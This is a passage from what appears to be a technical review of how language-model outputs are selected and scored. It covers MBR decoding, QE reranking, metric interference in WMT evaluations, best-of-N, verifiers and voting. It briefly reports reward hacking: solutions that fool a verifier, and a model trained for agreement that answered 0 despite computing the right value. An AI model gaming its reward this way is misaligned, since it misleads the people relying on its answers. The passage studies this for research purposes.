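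| Two-stage, MetricX only | not ready | 5 | 0.432 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both QE rerankers chose translations in which the rater found no errors. CometKiwi-23-XXL gave the out-of-stock version the lowest score of the five. MetricX rated it best, but by only 0.005 on a 25-point scale over one of the correct translations. The XCOMET-XXL scores all fall within a range of 0.003. The last two metrics evidently gave almost no weight to an error that carried a 10-point penalty in the human evaluation, so tiny differences elsewhere could determine which translation scored best.

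MetricX and XCOMET-XXL also gave the out-of-stock version the best score when they had the human reference. If that reference was accurate, a mistake shared by many candidates can't fully explain the choice, and the metrics themselves must have failed to penalize the error.

The example also shows the risk of relying on one rater. Two translations have nearly the same wording about the order not being ready, but the rater gave one no accuracy penalty and the other a 5-point penalty. One such inconsistency changes an average over 400 segments by only 0.0125, so it would take many to affect the main results.

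### Possible reasons for the missing gains

These results conflict with the earlier human evaluations that favoured MBR decoding and with the two 2023 studies in which reranking with MetricX-QE improved English–German translations. Here the same kind of reranking slightly worsened the English–German score, from 2.22 to 2.32.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the generator is the main difference. Older models made more fluency and style errors, which metrics can help to remove. Gemini's greedy output already had few fluency errors, so there was less to gain, and the harm from the metric's errors could outweigh the gain. Tan and colleagues' human study supports this, since reranking helped their largest model much less than their smallest. Gemini 1.0 Pro is now an old model, so the gains may be even smaller with current ones.

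Their explanation for the loss of accuracy is less convincing. They point out that the version of MetricX they used doesn't take the source as input, so MBR decoding can favour a fluent hallucination that appears in many pseudo-references. This may have happened in some cases, but MetricX-QE does take the source as input, and reranking with it produced even more accuracy errors (1.06 against 0.98).

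They also checked whether the metrics did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, and found no clear pattern. For English–German, MBR decoding with MetricX did worst on news, where the score rose from 1.95 to 3.47, while on speech it fell from 3.59 to 3.37. The samples for each kind of text are small, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar text were the problem.

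The choice of metric probably matters too. For English–German, MBR decoding scored 2.07 with COMET-22 and 2.74 with XCOMET-XXL, while reranking with CometKiwi-23-XXL scored 2.96. Many of the earlier successes used BLEURT as the utility, but the raters didn't assess MBR decoding with BLEURT here. Kovacs and colleagues doubt that BLEURT would have done much better, because its scores correlated with the human ratings about as weakly as the other metrics' scores did.

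The different baselines may also explain part of the conflict. Tan and colleagues compared reranking with a single random sample, whereas Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. If Gemini's greedy translations are better than its typical samples, selection has to make up that difference before it shows any gain over greedy decoding. No rater assessed a random sample from the pool, so selection may have improved on typical candidates without beating greedy decoding.

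### Why a different metric can miss the problem

Researchers have often assumed that automatic evaluation is safe if the evaluation metric differs from the one used to choose the outputs. Kovacs and colleagues tested this by scoring each method's outputs on 14 metrics. The table compares five of those metrics with the human scores. The automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs, including the six that the raters assessed.

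| Method | Human MQM (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| Two-stage, MetricX only | 1.53 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 50.7 |
| Two-stage, several metrics | 1.27 | 86.0 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 79.4 | 55.1 |

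None of these selections used XCOMET-XXL or CometKiwi-23-XXL, yet both metrics scored greedy decoding lowest. Someone who checked only these two metrics would have concluded that reranking with MetricX-QE clearly improved the translations, but the raters found more errors after reranking.

Unlike some other metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT ranked all five methods in the same order as the raters did. Their high scores for the several-metric pipeline may be inflated, because the pipeline used both of them, but they also scored the three methods based only on MetricX below greedy decoding.

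All five metrics rank the four selection methods in the same order as the raters and differ from the raters only in where they place greedy decoding. The table has only a few rows, but it suggests that automatic metrics can be fairly reliable for comparing similar selection methods and still be wrong about whether any of them improves on greedy decoding.

The simple model of reranking from earlier shows how this can happen. In that model, the winner of 100 candidates had an expected quality of 1.77 and an equally large expected error. If a second metric's errors are the same size on average and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's, the winner's expected score on the second metric is 1.77 + 0.5 × 1.77 = 2.66. The second metric is less biased than the first, but it still overstates the gain by half.

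The problem gets worse when the candidates are similar in quality, as they may be with a strong generator. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.25 instead of 1, the winner's expected quality is 0.15 and its expected error is 2.43. The second metric shows a gain of 1.37, about nine times the real gain. If greedy output is 0.5 better than the average candidate, the winner is 0.35 worse than greedy output, but the second metric scores it 0.87 higher. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches the XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-23-XXL columns.

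### Distorted scores for individual sentences

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues examined metric interference sentence by sentence in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. They used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised for translation, to generate 20 candidates per source by epsilon sampling. They then used MBR decoding to choose among the candidates, with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU as the utility.

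To separate real improvement from interference, they compared two changes to the model's greedy output. The first switched to the greedy output of a 70-billion-parameter version, which involves no metric. The second kept the small model and applied MBR decoding with COMET. They focused on English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest.

With the larger model, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of the segments. With MBR decoding, that share fell to about 63%, and most of the shift was towards segments where COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points. After MBR decoding, a COMET gain of that size doesn't show that people would prefer the output, although between ordinary systems it would mean that they prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

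Changing the utility to BLEURT shifted the COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly. The two metrics share some biases, so COMET wasn't an independent measure of the quality of translations chosen using BLEURT.

A comparison with human scores supported the same conclusion. Pombal and colleagues took the larger Tower-v2 model's English–Chinese translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation, which had been produced using MBR decoding with COMET. They compared these with translations by four other systems and did the same for GPT-4, which the human raters had ranked best. Relative to the human scores, COMET scored Tower-v2 more favorably than GPT-4. This evidence is less direct, because the two systems differ in much more than their decoding method.

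Interference was weaker when a metric influenced only the training data. Another experiment used a QE metric to select 80,000 training examples for a small language model from a pool of 10 million. Each metric used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. But scores on most other metrics, including BLEU, were also higher than with randomly selected examples, so the gains were probably at least partly real.

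### An attempt to correct the scores

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust, which uses a translation's scores on other metrics to estimate the COMET score it would normally get.

1. Collect translations that COMET didn't help to select, such as a model's greedy outputs, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
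3. Score the MBR translations with the other metrics and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If a translation has an unusually high COMET score but ordinary scores on other metrics, the prediction will be closer to ordinary. The method needs no human ratings, but it can't fully remove the bias because the other metrics may also overrate the selected translations.

They tested it on the 2024 WMT data with a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, let p_human be the p-value for one system being better according to the human ratings, and p_metric the corresponding value according to the metric. The measure is the average of

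1 − |p_human − p_metric|

over all pairs, so a metric scores well if it is about as confident as the human ratings are. The test used only pairs that included Tower-v2 with MBR decoding.

| Metric | All system pairs | Pairs with other top systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference across all pairs and only a small difference among the best systems. Replacing COMET with MetricX or CometKiwi would have made the evaluation slightly worse, even though COMET had selected the translations. One variant of MintAdjust reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 variants compared on the same data, so part of that gain may be luck.

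### Shared-task rankings

WMT's annual evaluations provide further evidence because they rank many systems by both automatic metrics and human ratings. In 2024, Tower-v2 with MBR decoding came first on the automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE or MBR.

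The human results appeared in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For most language pairs, the automatic score, AutoRank, combined three learned metrics with two language-model judges. The best system scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

The most striking gap between the automatic and human rankings involved training rather than reranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained with XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge as rewards, had the best AutoRank in all but one of the human-rated language pairs, while human raters most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. For English–Japanese, the raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 79.9 out of 100 and Gemini 85.8. Kocmi and colleagues report similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking.

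Comparing two related systems gives a more mixed picture. CommandA is a general language model that the organisers prompted for translations. CommandA-WMT is a version of CommandA that was trained further for the task and uses MBR decoding. The table shows the language pairs in which raters scored both systems out of 100. It omits Maasai, where both scored below 2.

| Language pair | AutoRank, CommandA | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, CommandA | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
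|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

CommandA-WMT had the better automatic score in all six language pairs. Human raters preferred it in four of them, so the changes often helped, but they rated it slightly worse for German and much worse for Egyptian Arabic. The further training may account for as much of these differences as the MBR decoding does.

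The Arabic result is another case of output in the wrong language, or at least the wrong variety. The task asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic. The three systems with the best AutoRank scored between 1.4 and 3.2 with the human raters, and two of them used both MBR decoding and QE. GPT-4.1 had a middling AutoRank of 6.7 but scored 77.0 with the raters. As with the wrong-language translations described earlier, QE metrics probably wouldn't penalize this error, and MBR decoding wouldn't help if most of the samples shared it.

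Human raters ranked Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter model used with both MBR decoding and QE, first for English–Chinese, with a score of 88.4 against 83.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its AutoRank was only the fourth best. The evaluation doesn't show how Algharb would have done without selection, so we can't tell how much MBR decoding and QE contributed.

AutoRank also helped decide which systems the raters assessed, because there were too many to rate them all. A system with good translations but poor automatic scores might therefore never have reached the human evaluation. This makes it easier to use the rankings to find systems that the metrics overrate than systems that they underrate.

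### Choosing among translations by strong systems

The 2025 ratings can also be used to test how well metrics choose among strong translations of the same text. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 English paragraphs for each target language, Chinese and Russian. For each paragraph, they picked eight of the rated translations at random and compared the human ranking with the rankings from several metrics.

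CometKiwi-23-XXL was the best metric, but its Kendall correlation was only 0.052 for Chinese and 0.086 for Russian. Its top choice matched the raters' top choice about as often as a random pick would, or one time in eight.

Language models did better when they compared two translations at a time. Wu and colleagues had a model judge every pair in both orders and ranked the translations by wins minus losses. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.224 for Chinese and 0.306 for Russian. Its top choice matched the raters' in 20.2% of cases for Chinese and 36.0% for Russian.

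The human scores are noisy. In the WMT25 data, the correlation between annotators was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian, so no automatic method is likely to agree with them very closely. But noise can't be the main reason for the metrics' poor results, because the language-model judges did much better on the same ratings.

The test differs from ordinary reranking because the eight translations came from different systems and the texts were whole paragraphs. Some of the systems had used learned metrics in training or selection, which may have made their outputs especially hard for similar metrics to judge. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a metric that can rank weak and strong systems can also choose the best of several strong translations.

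### Human references as a standard

Automatic evaluation normally relies on human references, which may no longer be better than the translations under test. Kim and colleagues examined the scores that WMT's MQM raters gave the references. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The share of references with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across the nine pairs.

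The exception in the earlier years was the 2023 Chinese–English set, where the reference ranked 12th of 16 and 87% of its segments had errors. Kovacs and colleagues therefore kept the source texts but replaced the references with better ones. The better references may be why Chinese–English was the only pair in which their raters scored the human translations above Gemini's greedy output.

In the 2025 WMT evaluation, human translations were still in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best system scored 77.6. Whether a reference is good enough depends on the language and the translator.

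A poor reference makes small differences between strong translations hard to measure. If the greedy output is better than the reference, a translation can improve on that output while becoming less similar to the reference. Errors in the reference can also change which system scores higher. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems with clean and deliberately damaged references. When they replaced names in the references, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 reversed the order of one to three of the 36 system pairs, and chrF reversed six to eight. The altered references may also have differed in other ways. Five of the seven kinds of damage reversed at most two pairs.

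They also tried to fix the weakness on names by combining each reference-based metric with its QE counterpart. Averaging the two scores can't help, because the QE score is the same with either reference. Taking the lower of the two helped xCOMET-XXL, which had scored the translation higher with the damaged reference in 38% of segments and now did so in 21%. But this was largely because the lower score was the QE score, which doesn't use the reference, in 55% to 80% of segments.

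A reference can be useful even if it isn't the best available translation. A human translator normally writes it without seeing the candidates or their scores, so it provides information that the selecting metric hasn't influenced. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) concludes in its subtitle that "References Still Help".

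In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic metric gave post-edited human translations, which people made by editing an existing translation, an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. Only human ratings can show whether the gap reflects quality or a bias in the metric, and the paper leaves that question to WMT's official evaluation.

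## Reward models, judges and voting outside translation

The methods for choosing among a language model's sampled answers to a maths problem or a chat request are much the same as in translation. *Best-of-N* sampling returns the answer with the highest score from a reward model, so it is QE reranking with a different scorer. The scorer can also be a *verifier*, a model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, or an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade answers.

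### Voting as MBR decoding

For questions with a short final answer, the usual alternative to best-of-N is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The model works through the problem several times, and the most common final answer wins. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that this is MBR decoding with a utility that checks only whether two final answers match:

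u(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 1 if yᵢ and yⱼ have the same final answer, and 0 otherwise

(1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ) = the share of samples with the same final answer as yᵢ

Samples with the most common answer therefore have the highest average utility. The utility doesn't depend on the reasoning, so solutions that reach the same answer in different ways raise one another's average utility.

A vote can also use a verifier's scores. One way is to let only the top-ranked samples vote, which makes the method a two-stage pipeline with exact match as the utility. Another is weighted voting, which keeps all the samples but adds up the scores for each answer instead of counting its votes. The invented example below has six samples with three different answers.

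| Final answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Votes among the top three | Sum of scores | Sum of squared scores | Sum of tenth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 | 3 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.80, 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 18, and a vote among the top three returns 15. Weighted voting can return any of them, depending on how steeply a sample's weight rises with its score. *Score × Decoder* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which some scores based on the model's own probabilities ranged so widely that one sample could dominate the vote, which then behaved much like best-of-N.

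With less extreme weights, weighted voting can beat both of the methods it combines, majority voting and best-of-N. It did so in *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) on the AIME 2024 competition problems, with at least eight solutions per problem. But that set has only 30 problems, and the models were small, at 1.5 billion parameters.

### An early verifier for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that a learned verifier can fail when it has too many solutions to choose from. They finetuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on school maths problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model to predict the labels. When this verifier chose among 100 solutions to each new problem, the results were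 slightly better than single answers from a finetuned model with 175 billion parameters.

Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The labels may have contributed, because a solution with flawed reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right answer.

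They also tried a majority vote among the solutions that the verifier ranked highest, which improved the results further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30, or 1% of the pool, with 3,200. These filters are much stricter than the 25% that Kovacs and colleagues kept in translation. One reason is probably that the small generator was right only about a fifth of the time on a single answer, so a longer list would have let common wrong answers outvote the right one.

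### When each rule finds the right answer

Best-of-N is right when the highest-scoring correct solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Majority of the Bests* that if the scores of correct and wrong solutions overlap, the result can still depend on chance even with a very large pool. On one multiple-choice maths question, a single sample was right 30% of the time, and best-of-N was right less than 80% of the time at every pool size they tried. On about 175 of 500 such questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right.

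The method estimates which answer best-of-N would return most often. It repeatedly draws m of the N samples with replacement, takes the highest-scoring sample from each draw, and returns the most common answer among them. It needs no new samples from the generator. It beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark.

The method is equivalent to a weighted vote in which the weights depend on rank. The sample ranked k-th out of N wins a draw with probability

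((N − k + 1)/N)^m − ((N − k)/N)^m

In the example with six samples, if m is 2, the answer 15 wins 44% of the draws, 18 wins 31% and 12 wins 25%. An extreme score helps a sample only by raising its rank. But m has to be well below N. If m equaled N, the top sample would appear in about 63% of the draws and win all of those, so the method would return the best-of-N answer.

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) worked out when voting and best-of-N fail in the worst case. They assume that each problem has one correct answer, which the generator gives with probability p. The reward model's scores run from 0 to 1, and ε² is their mean squared error over the generator's samples.

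Majority voting fails if a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Weighted voting can fail even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the correct answer makes up 10% of the samples and scores 1, while a partly correct answer makes up 30% and scores 0.5. The totals are then 0.10 and 0.15, so the partly correct answer wins.

Best-of-N needs about 1/p samples to have a good chance of including the correct answer, but its worst-case loss grows in proportion to √(Nε²), up to a limit. The best N is therefore around 1/p, but p isn't known in advance.

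Di and colleagues' solution is to discard answers that appear too rarely and return the highest-scoring answer among the rest. This reverses the two-stage pipeline, because agreement does the filtering and the reward model makes the final choice. It works because a common answer can't be badly overrated without raising the reward model's average error. An answer with probability q and scoring error Δ contributes qΔ² to ε², so

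Δ ≤ ε/√q

If ε is 0.1, the reward model can overrate an answer that makes up 25% of the samples by at most 0.2, but it can overrate one that makes up 1% by as much as 1, the full length of the scale. With a suitable threshold, the worst-case loss is roughly √(ε²/p) plus the scoring error on the correct answer. Di and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows.

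They tested the method on 500 competition-style maths problems, with 500 samples per problem from a 4-billion-parameter model. Each answer's score was the average reward of the samples that gave it.

| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |
| Highest reward among answers given at least twice | 86.0% |
| Highest reward among answers given at least 3 times | 86.8% |
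| Highest reward among answers given at least 8 times | 87.4% |

Discarding answers that appeared only once in 500 samples gained 2.4 points over best-of-N. This is direct evidence that the reward model was overrating rare wrong answers, and that requiring an answer to appear at least twice was enough to remove many of them. The advantage over majority voting is less certain, because it was at most one point, or five problems, and Di and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test problems themselves. On the harder AIME problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 samples, while their method beat both best-of-N and majority voting from 200 samples up.

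### An LLM judge with and without sampled references

An LLM judge can compare responses to open-ended requests, where voting fails because there is no final answer to count. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used judges that can grade a response either alone or against a reference, so they could compare best-of-N and MBR decoding with the same scorer. Most of the translation studies could not do this.

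They sampled 30 responses per prompt from each of five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o then gave the selected responses scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The table shows the average gain over greedy decoding.

| Judge used for selection | Best-of-N | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
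| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR decoding did better with all six judges. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judges grade more accurately when they have a reference, and that averaging over 30 references cancels some of their mistakes. The grading scale may also have helped. Prometheus gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so many of the 30 responses must tie when it grades each one alone, but averaging scores over many comparisons can break those ties.

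A result with the reward model Starling-RM-7B supports this last explanation. Starling can't use references, but it gives finer scores. Best-of-N with Starling gained 0.34 points, slightly more than MBR decoding with the smaller Prometheus judge. Starling also does much better than that judge on a test of chat responses, so it may just be the better scorer for this task. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that MBR decoding beats the best available reference-free scorer. MBR decoding also needs about 900 judge calls per prompt instead of 30.

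The human evidence is limited. Four volunteers compared responses to 60 prompts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. They preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding in 18 cases (30.0%) and greedy decoding in 10 (16.7%), with the rest tied. That difference could easily be due to chance. For best-of-N, the figures were 21.7% and 18.3%. GPT-4o may also share biases with the judges that made the selections, as related translation metrics do.

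The gains from MBR decoding were largest for writing tasks and smaller for maths and coding, even though writing tasks have no single right answer. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues sampled at a low temperature of 0.3. The responses to a prompt therefore probably took similar approaches, and agreement could favour the better-executed ones. In a test with one of the models, results dropped sharply at temperatures above 1. The gains therefore don't show that agreement would work well among responses that take very different approaches.

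Sampled references also help only if the generator knows the relevant facts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, warn that a judge without a reference may hallucinate when it checks factual claims. When their judge isn't confident enough, it searches the web and grades the response again. A web page can supply a fact that the generator gets wrong in every sample.

### Adding agreement to the reward

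The two kinds of score can also be combined in a single sum. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select

ŷ = argmax R(x, yᵢ) + β · (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where R is the reward and u measures how similar two responses are in meaning. If β is 0, this is best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding.

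A sum can succeed where a two-stage pipeline fails. In the two shop examples from earlier sections, no shortlist length gave the right translation in both. If the QE score replaces the reward, the sum rejects the unrelated sentence when β is above about 0.1 and the common wrong verb when β is below about 2.1, so any value in between works for both. The QE score still counts in the final choice, so a candidate that scores much better on it can win despite a moderate lack of agreement.

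Jinnai and colleagues tested the combined rule on chatbot requests, with up to 128 responses per request and three fairly weak reward models. Those models' rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of the stronger reward model that judged the results. The combined rule outperformed both best-of-N and MBR decoding in a wide range of settings. Since the judge was also a reward model, it may have shared some errors with the ones used for selection.

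They also tried the more common penalty, based on how improbable a response is under the generator, but it didn't improve on best-of-N in most cases. That penalty treats "I will" and "I'll" as completely different texts, whereas a similarity measure treats them as nearly the same.

Other defences change only the reward side. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates, using scores for safety and task success, and found only a modest benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

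### Tasks between translation and open-ended writing

Speech recognition should suit MBR decoding even better than translation, because a recording leaves little freedom in how to transcribe it. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, tested this with BLEU as the utility. On clean English recordings, Whisper-large-v3's word error rate fell from 3.6% with beam search to 3.1% with MBR decoding over four samples and 2.9% with 64. But on a set of meeting recordings with added noise, the error rate rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Agreement among the samples may have been less useful there because the samples were unreliable, as with the small translation model in Freitag and colleagues' experiments.

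Exact-match voting works badly when outputs are too detailed to be identical. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the errors in translations. Two sensible annotations may differ by a few characters, and a majority vote then counts them as unrelated.

F1, the standard similarity measure for this task, gives partial credit, but if one annotation marks no errors, any annotation that marks even one scores zero against it. Lyu and colleagues replaced F1 with a softer measure that depends on how many characters the two annotations treat differently and how severe the marked errors are. For a 100-character translation, an annotation that marks five characters as a minor error scores about 0.98 against an empty annotation, and one that marks 40 as a major error scores about 0.65.

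With enough samples, MBR decoding with the softer measure located errors significantly better than majority voting. However, the results were scored with the same measure, so part of the gain may be metric interference. On measures not used for selection, MBR decoding generally matched or beat voting.

### Minority answers and exact checks

Voting fails when the generator rarely produces the correct answer, so *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes the next step of a solution, and the method accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution so far is likely to lead to the right answer. If the method rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five proposals per step. The method then chooses an answer by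 voting across the finished solutions.

This method achieved higher average accuracy across five reasoning benchmarks than voting, weighted voting and several kinds of search. It can make a rare correct answer common. But the votes now depend on the verifier, so a flawed step that the verifier overrates could appear in many of the solutions. Random acceptance reduces this risk compared with always keeping the highest-scoring step.

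Agreement becomes even less informative if developers train a generator to maximize it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, a model rewarded for matching the majority converges on its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems. In one case, the model correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

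An exact check can find the correct answer even if a wrong one is more common. Suppose the correct answer makes up 5% of the samples and one wrong answer makes up 30%. A program that can recognize a correct answer with certainty finds one in a pool of 100 with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and a larger pool raises that probability. Proof checkers come close to this for formal mathematics. Tests can do the same for computer programs, but only for the behaviour they cover. Translation has exact checks only for narrow details such as numbers.

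Neither a learned verifier nor unanimous agreement among samples guarantees a correct answer. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), eight samples from a model with 14 billion parameters all gave the same answer to 35 problems, and six of those answers were wrong. A verifier that examined solutions step by step approved 105 answers over three runs, of which 92 (88%) were right, compared with 83% for unanimous agreement. The verifier wrote about as much text per problem as the eight samples together, but it also read about 11 times as much.
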